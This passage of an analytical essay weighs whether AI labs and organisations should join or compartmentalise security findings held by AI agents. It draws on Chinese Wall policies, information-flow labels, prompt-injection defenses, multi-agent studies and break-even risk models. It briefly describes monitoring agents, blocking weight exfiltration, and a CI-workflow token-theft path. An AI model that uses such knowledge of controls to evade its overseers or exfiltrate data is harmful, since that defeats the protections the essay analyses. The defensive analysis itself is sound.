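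Accounts of what the labs did next differ slightly. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them paused. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites two unnamed people who said that all three had. They said Google's research nearly stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic paused in October. The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause.

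The same sources said the NSA was considering stricter rules. These included requiring security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work and giving the agency the first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. A clearance rule would come close to classifying this research in practice, even though private companies produced it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

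Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, wants caution about disclosure but no slowdown in research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that labs should coordinate with security agencies, especially when defenders need time to respond. But she argues that people trust cryptography because researchers have openly tried to break it for decades, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

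Keeping a weakness secret achieves less the sooner someone else would find it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of June 2027, about seven months after their statement. If a hostile state has a 5% chance each month of finding a given weakness by itself, its chance of finding it within those seven months is 30%, so guarding the finding against theft is clearly worthwhile. At 20% a month, the chance is 79%, and secrecy mostly delays a discovery the state would probably make anyway.

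Goldwasser's distinction is sound in both cases. Restricting a finding helps as long as rivals lack it, whereas a pause also stops the lab from discovering which other systems need replacing. The best argument for a pause is that each new finding adds to a collection that the labs may be unable to protect. In February, Anthropic did not claim that it could protect its own weights from a determined state. If that is still true, officials have some reason to prefer that certain findings not be made yet. If the labs can protect the findings as well as the NSA would, the case for a pause is much weaker.

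### Compared with a bank or a hospital

An internal model does not need a stricter rule just because it belongs to an AI lab. Many of a lab's agents review ordinary product code, and an intruder who took over one would get roughly what an intruder at a bank would get. State hackers also attack other companies, as F5 reported in 2025. In the short run, an attack on a hospital may do more harm than one on a lab, because patients can die while the hospital's systems are down.

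A stricter rule makes sense when the agent can reach systems that store or process the weights. The agent, and any record of an unfixed flaw on a path to the weights, should be protected at least as well as the weights themselves. A bank can eventually make most of a stolen security picture useless, but if an intruder uses a lab's picture to copy the weights, the lab cannot alter that copy or monitor its use. The lab therefore needs controls that block a transfer before it happens, in addition to any sampling of the agent's actions afterwards.

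The risk also depends on how much more capable the internal model is than the models attackers already have. An intruder who takes over a bank's agent usually gets a model that anyone can rent, though perhaps with fewer restrictions. But taking over an agent running something like Model 2 gives the intruder abilities that may not be available anywhere else. This reason for stricter protection weakens once the lab sells an equally capable model. Before then, the lab could reduce the risk by having an older model do the routine security work, though the older model would probably miss some flaws that the newer one would catch.

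Unfixed weaknesses in other people's systems justify strict protection even if the agent that found them cannot reach the lab's model weights. The weaknesses a bank finds are mostly in its own systems, where its staff can fix them, but a flaw in widely used cryptography affects millions of organizations that cannot all replace it quickly and had no say in how the lab stored the discovery. The same would apply to a security company that found such a flaw with a rented model.

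## Dividing the picture into compartments, and what that costs

An organization can also deal with aggregation risk by keeping its records apart. Premise 5 is that dividing the security picture prevents more harm than it causes. Division helps when a thief gets only part of the picture, but it does harm when an attack path stays open because no agent or employee saw enough of the records to notice it.

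### Need-to-know and the Chinese Wall

Under the need-to-know rule, even people with the right clearance may read something only if their task requires it. Agencies apply the rule by dividing information into compartments, each open only to people who need it for their task. An officer cleared for top-secret material on submarines may therefore know nothing about satellites. In 2026, AI labs similarly restricted access to their findings on widely used cryptography.

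Need-to-know requires somebody to decide in advance who will need what. A rule from finance instead limits what someone may read next based on what they have already read. Brewer and Nash formalized it in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989) for analysts who advise companies that may compete with each other.

In their model, all the files about one company form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict-of-interest class. An analyst may read at most one dataset in each class. A new analyst can start with any company. After reading about oil company A, the analyst may still read about a bank, but not about oil company B. A manager who wants the analyst to cover for a sick colleague has to check what the analyst has already read, which an ordinary need-to-know list doesn't record.

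A company could put the payroll server's firewall rules and its patch list in one conflict class. No agent could then work out that the server is exposed and unpatched, but this is also the combination a defender most wants to find. Brewer and Nash's partial answer for finance was to let analysts compare companies whose identities were disguised in the data. Disguised security records could tell a manager how many servers have serious flaws, but an engineer can't patch a server without knowing which one it is.

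Their rule on writing is even harder to apply. An analyst could copy oil company A's secrets into a bank's file, where a colleague advising oil company B might read them. To prevent this, the rule stops people from writing to one dataset if they can read undisguised information in another. A security agent that could read both source code and firewall rules would have nowhere to record a finding that depended on both.

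The classes may also oversimplify conflicts. *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (2024) recounts an objection, made the year the model appeared, that two parties can each have a conflict with a third but not with each other. In a company, a password file is dangerous when combined with either a list of the systems the passwords open or the staff directory, but the list and the directory may be harmless together. Listing the dangerous pairs would probably work better than sorting every record into a class.

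Brewer and Nash also apply the rule to people, not to the programs people run. Otherwise an analyst could read about both oil companies by opening each file in a different program. Companies that divide their AI systems would have the same problem if one employee could log in and question every agent.

### Ways to divide an AI system

Organizations can divide an AI system in several ways, and each leaves something joined.

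| Method | What it separates | What it leaves joined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate instance for each domain | The contexts, and the logins if each instance has its own | Any shared findings store, and whatever one employee can ask all the instances |
| Access granted for each task | What an agent can read at one time | Notes from earlier tasks, and the service that grants access |
| Labels that follow data | Sensitive output from ordinary output | Everything an agent with a high label has read |
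| Short-lived environments | Material from different test runs | The stores that survive each run |
| Early deletion of findings | Old weaknesses from current ones | The logins an intruder could use to find them again |
| Separately trained components | What the model learned from different training data | Anything a user or program puts in the context |

A company can start a new agent for every job, and that agent will have read nothing. This gives AI systems an advantage over the analysts in Brewer and Nash's Chinese Wall model, who can't forget a client. The advantage disappears if the agent begins by reading earlier agents' notes, so a Chinese Wall for agents would have to count stored memory as something the agent has read.

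When access depends on the task, software outside the model should enforce the limits. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested whether language models could apply database permission rules themselves. The models kept answering some questions they should have refused and refusing others that the user was entitled to ask. An agent without a login to the payroll database cannot disclose its contents by mistake.

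Short-lived environments and early deletion limit how much security data accumulates. OpenAI already discards the environments in which its agents test exploits, but it keeps the findings. Deleting the findings too would leave less for an attacker to steal, though copies might survive in transcripts and backups.

### Labels that follow the data

Labels can spread until they cover almost everything, as the high-water mark rule shows. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how much the arrangement of agents affects this spread. The simulated agents used no language model and carried out random tasks, mostly of 20 steps, with some steps bringing in sensitive data. An agent that touched the data, directly or through a message, kept the sensitive label permanently. The researchers counted the steps that ran under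 the label, because a strict system might block them.

Spreading the work over more agents reduced the share of labelled steps, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents. Linking every agent directly to every other agent worked best, but the number of links to monitor grows quickly, from 10 with five agents to 190 with 20.

Routing messages through a central coordinator was the worst of the four standard layouts, because the coordinator picks up the label of everything it forwards. With four sensitive steps, this layout put about five percentage points more of the work under the label than direct links did. If a company gave each domain its own security agent and then added a coordinator to combine their reports, the coordinator would hold the whole picture.

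No layout stopped the spread, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. A more precise method keeps only the labels of inputs that influenced an output. *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels this way for an agent based on a small model, Qwen3-8B, with an episode miss rate of 3.9%. That rate may be acceptable for office documents, but even one missed label could let the text of a working exploit out of its compartment.

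Strict enforcement can prevent agents from completing useful work. In *SPA* (2026), agents completed 53.0% of a set of test tasks without data-flow rules and 29.0% with them, a drop of almost half. The rules cut the success rate of attacks only from 0.4% to zero. The test covers prompt injection, but a company might also want the rules to prevent leaks that happen without an attacker.

Hiding data from the model may involve a smaller tradeoff. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a system that replaces untrusted text with named placeholders, so the model can pass the text between tools without reading it. The system does not use placeholders for confidential data, but a similar method could let an agent move a password from a store to a login program without the password entering the context. It would help less with firewall rules, since the agent has to read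 those to judge them.

### Components trained on restricted data

Dividing a model's weights matters only if the organization trains a model on its restricted records. An early method, *AdapterSwap* (2024), trained a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) for each category of access. *Permit* (2026) argues that maintaining separate modules becomes a substantial burden as the number of roles and domains grows.

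Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built the separation into the original training. Their model has a shared core and a small module for each restricted subject. Training on restricted text always updates that subject's module but updates the core only some of the time. Most of the restricted knowledge then collects in the module, which the operator can switch off.

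The test model had 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a fairly rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. With a module off, the model did about as badly on that subject as one that had never trained on it, and a short round of further training restored little of the ability. One training run covered five access profiles and used a fifth of the computation needed to train five models.

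The method reduced general ability only slightly. In a simpler test with children's stories, the modular model did as well on the shared material as an ordinary model that had finished 94% of its training, compared with 96% for separately trained models. When half of the training data had no label, the modular design removed a subject more cleanly than filtering the data did, scoring 0.60 against 0.85 (lower is cleaner). This would benefit companies with incompletely labelled records.

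*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that dividing privileged knowledge cleanly from general ability is nearly impossible without degrading the model. Roland and colleagues' results count against this claim for broad subjects and models of up to 5 billion parameters, but they have not shown that clean separation works at the size of leading models. They also accept that overlapping subjects may be inseparable, and a company's payroll and sales networks have much more in common than virology and Lisp.

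A stricter design controls which components run. Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, added private components to existing models and had trusted software choose the public or private set before any of them ran. The private components raised scores on an outside test by 18.7 percentage points for authorized users, and unauthorized requests never reached them. Huang and Singh note that the public model might still have the same ability. Their design also cannot divide what an agent reads during a task.

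### The UK hackathons

In 2026, UK government teams found that looking across many services at once can be very useful. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly hackathons in which teams used leading models to scan public code. Over a month, nine government organizations made 407 findings for £13,000 in token fees, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, departments fixed all the critical and high-risk weaknesses they judged exploitable.

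The models traced flaws across services, which the centre says traditional scanners cannot do. One team ran ordinary scanners first, then had a model combine the findings into attack paths, with a separate agent for each path. An agent that could see only one service would have missed any path that crossed into another. The centre doesn't say how many of the 407 findings involved more than one service.

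Finding the one flaw it describes in detail did not require such a broad view, because an agent confined to the affected repository could have discovered the whole attack path. The repository supported an important digital service, and an outsider could post a specially written comment that caused an automated workflow to run the outsider's code. The attacker might then have stolen access tokens and used them to take over the repository.

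The most successful teams used models as "tightly scoped components" in a larger process. The scoping limited how much each model had to do at once, but the process as a whole could still cover many services, so these teams' success doesn't necessarily support compartments. Another department's approach fits compartments better, because it turned an audit of hundreds of services into five reusable sets of instructions that other teams could apply without seeing the findings behind them. Sharing a method this way resembles sharing Brewer and Nash's disguised data, except that the method remains useful to the person doing the repairs.

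The teams used public code partly because it had already passed thorough checks before publication, so they could send it to model providers with little extra review. Attackers could read that code too, so the collected findings were more sensitive than the code itself. The second phase extends to closed code, which departments will have to review more carefully before sending, and a leak would do them more harm. The centre also found that many models close to the leading ones scan code about equally well when the process is good. Some departments might therefore run a model on their own machines instead of sending closed code to an outside provider.

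### When each agent has only some of the facts

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts an older test from social psychology into HiddenBench, a set of 65 problems that measure what happens when agents have to reach an answer from facts divided among them.

In one problem, four agents choose where people should go to escape a flood. All four know the same seven facts, which make a hill look like the worst choice. Each also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is already just below the bridge to the city, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the town, and a fire is blocking the truck. Together, these four facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the hill. No agent knows that the others have different information. An attack path can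 be scattered in the same way across tickets that each look unimportant.

Across 15 models, groups with divided facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single model with all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups and 98.1% with all the facts. Discussion raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, though the larger groups were tested on only a few problems. If security agents behave similarly, a company may lose much more accuracy by adding a seventh compartment than by adding a second.

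Human groups have the same trouble. On three of the problems, they scored 38.5% after discussion, while people who had all the facts scored 60.4%. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of many such studies, which found that groups spend much more time discussing what everybody knows than what only one member knows.

When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything at the start, accuracy rose to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models could combine the facts once they had them. But full disclosure removes the compartments, so it doesn't help a company that wants to keep them.

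A milder procedure is more promising. Each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason the leading choice might be wrong. GPT-4.1 groups rose from 3.7% to 80.0% on 18 of the problems. A company could let its network agent pass on two facts about a server instead of 400 firewall rules. But the exchange, like an agent's two-page summary of those rules, would leave a short record of what mattered most.

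*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic material, including contracts, company accounts, medical papers and software. It identified the facts each decision required and divided them among agents. Across eight models, success fell by 22.9 percentage points compared with giving one model all the facts. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find their facts in longer documents. Only the first drop clearly results from dividing the facts, since a single model would also have to search the documents.

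Some of the loss came from how agents asked for information. In the finance problems, a coordinator that asked one agent at a time specific questions scored lower than a system in which every agent spoke in turn. The gap was 17.8 points when each agent had one of the necessary facts and 31.4 points when one agent had nearly all of them. The coordinator often asked too narrow a question and got only part of the information the agent had. Granting access task by task has the same weakness if an agent must name a record before it can see which records exist.

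Sharing everything caused problems too. In a set of tax problems, some agents had none of the necessary facts. When these agents received documents to read and comment on, the group's success rate fell from 69.7% to 22.5%. Removing their messages from the record brought it back up to 68.9%. A company that connected every log and wiki page to its security agents might get worse findings as well as suffer more damage from a theft.

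*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided data equally among the agents in each group and set them 30 computing tasks. The easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, required only collecting results. The hardest, such as sorting a list, could require any agent to use data from any other. In the table, the amount of data grows with the number of agents, and all results are for the model GPT-OSS-120B.

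| Agents sharing the data | Easiest tasks, one agent with everything | Easiest tasks, divided | Hardest tasks, one agent with everything | Hardest tasks, divided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

Searching for attack paths is probably like the harder tasks, since a weakness in one system may matter only because of a permission in another. Scanning repositories for leaked passwords is closer to the easier ones, and dividing it would hurt the results less.

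There is also a mathematical reason for division to hurt. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares an agent that sees the full context C with agents that see only messages M derived from it. If Y is the correct answer, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. An ideal reader of the full context therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Real models are not ideal readers, as the falling scores of the single agents in the table show, and Cloudflare found that its agents lost track when their contexts filled up. So the theorem doesn't require a company to put everything in one context.

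Better training can reduce the loss. Park and colleagues trained a small model to work in teams, and its average score on unfamiliar finance problems rose from 25.5% to 40.8%. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes four agents counting how often a word appears in their separate lists. Before training, they exchanged only their counts, one of which was wrong, and all gave the wrong total. After training, one agent posted its whole list along with another wrong count, and a teammate corrected it. The group succeeded by sharing raw data, which compartments are meant to prevent.

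### Oak Ridge and the 9/11 Commission

The Manhattan Project used compartments to protect its secrets. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls visiting research groups in Chicago to learn what each was working on. When one scientist described a problem that the group had spent three months on, Feynman suggested another approach, and the scientist solved the problem in half an hour.

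At Oak Ridge, where the project enriched uranium, keeping information separate was dangerous. Staff handled uranium in water without knowing that water slows neutrons, which lets a much smaller amount of uranium start a chain reaction. The project sent Feynman to make the plant safe. Chemjobber (2013), a chemistry blog, quotes his account. A lieutenant passed on a colonel's instruction to give the staff safety rules without explaining neutrons, to "keep things separate". The managers gave way after Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules unless they understood how the process worked, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant otherwise.

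Feynman believed the plant would have blown up if nobody had dealt with the problem. The National Park Service confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge, but the details come from his own recollections, and he enjoyed telling a good story. If his account is right, the staff needed some physics that their compartment had excluded, but not the design of the bomb. Similarly, a network agent could learn that a server has a serious flaw without access to the source code.

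The 9/11 Commission criticized need-to-know for assuming that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. The National Security Agency had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, one of the hijackers, in January 2000. Other officials could have obtained it by asking, but nobody did. In other cases, the information went out in a restricted channel, or someone asked for it and the agency holding it could not share it. The commission also noted that officials risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little.

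It recommended letting officials search databases across agencies. Reports would separate the information from the sources and methods behind it, users could ask for more detail under set rules, and the network would record who read what. A company could adopt much of this by letting every team see that a server has a serious unfixed flaw while restricting access to the working exploit.

Broad sharing later allowed very large leaks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables, which she could read because the State Department had put them on a network it shared with the military. The Snowden leaks followed three years later. Both cases show that agencies could widen access faster than they could control what people did with it. The commission had asked for controls on access to data as well as more sharing, so the leaks are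 not evidence that its full proposal would have failed.

Searching for one hijacker or repairing one server doesn't require bulk copying. Limits on the number of records a user can download might have stopped Manning without keeping information from an analyst with a specific question. These limits would work less well on a security agent, because its summaries are short enough to stay under them.

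### A break-even calculation

Whether dividing the picture is worthwhile depends on how many attack paths a joined system would close and how likely it is to leak the picture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organization has attack paths that cross domains, so its defenders would find them only with a joined system. Each year, attackers have a 1% chance of finding and exploiting each path on their own. The joined system gets half of the paths fixed, but it has a 2% chance a year of being breached, after which attackers have a 50% chance of exploiting each remaining path.

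If p is the attackers' own chance of exploiting a path, f the share of paths fixed, b the chance of a breach, and e the chance of exploitation after one, then the yearly risk for each original path in the joined system is

(1 − f) × [(1 − b) × p + b × e]

With these numbers, the risk is 0.5 × (0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50%), or 0.99%. In the divided system it stays at 1%, so the two risks are nearly equal.

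| Attackers' own yearly chance (p) | Share of paths fixed (f) | Chance of a breach (b) | Risk per path, joined | Risk per path, divided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1% | 80% | 2% | 0.40% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% | 5% | 1.7% | 1% |
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 0.69% | 1% |
| 3% | 50% | 5% | 2.7% | 3% |

To be worthwhile, the joined system has to fix about half of the paths if the chance of a breach is 2%, and about 71% if it is 5%. The last row shows that joining the records becomes more attractive as attackers improve, because an open path is then more dangerous even if nobody steals a map of it. AISI's models found a five-step path with only an ordinary researcher's access, which suggests that attackers' chance of finding a path without a stolen map is rising.

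Systems with similar averages can differ in how many paths attackers exploit at once. With 100 paths, both systems in the first row average about one exploited path a year. In the divided system, attackers mostly exploit paths one at a time, but in the joined system there is a 2% chance that they exploit about 25 in the same year. An organization that could survive one intrusion but not 25 should prefer division when the averages are close. The example also favours division by assuming that breaching a single compartment reveals no paths, though some paths lie within one compartment, as in the UK repository.

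Repair speed can reverse the result. In the table, engineers close the fixed paths on the first day of the year. Suppose instead that the joined system finds all the paths on that day, that engineers fix 80% of them after a delay, and that a breach is equally likely on any day and exposes only the paths still open. With a 2% chance of a breach, the yearly risk per path is about 0.5% if repairs take one month, 0.8% if they take three, and 1.2% if they take six. Joining the records stops being worthwhile when repairs take about four and a half months. A company that is slow to install patches might do better to speed up repairs before it connects more data to its agents.

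The risk also depends on how long the picture stays joined. In the original example, suppose the organization connects its domains for one month a year, fixes half of the paths immediately, deletes the remaining findings and revokes the logins. If breaches are equally likely in every month, the chance of a breach during that month is about 0.17%, and the yearly risk per path falls from 0.99% to about 0.54%. Deleting the findings without revoking the logins would reduce the risk less.

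Deletion is practical only if the organization can find the flaws again without much expense or work. The tokens might be affordable at £32 per finding, but staff would have to repeat the checking, and they would need some record of the known flaws they had decided to leave open. New code also creates new paths during the other eleven months. A patient intruder, such as the one in Mozilla's bug tracker, could already be inside when the organization joins its records, so breaches are not equally likely in every month.
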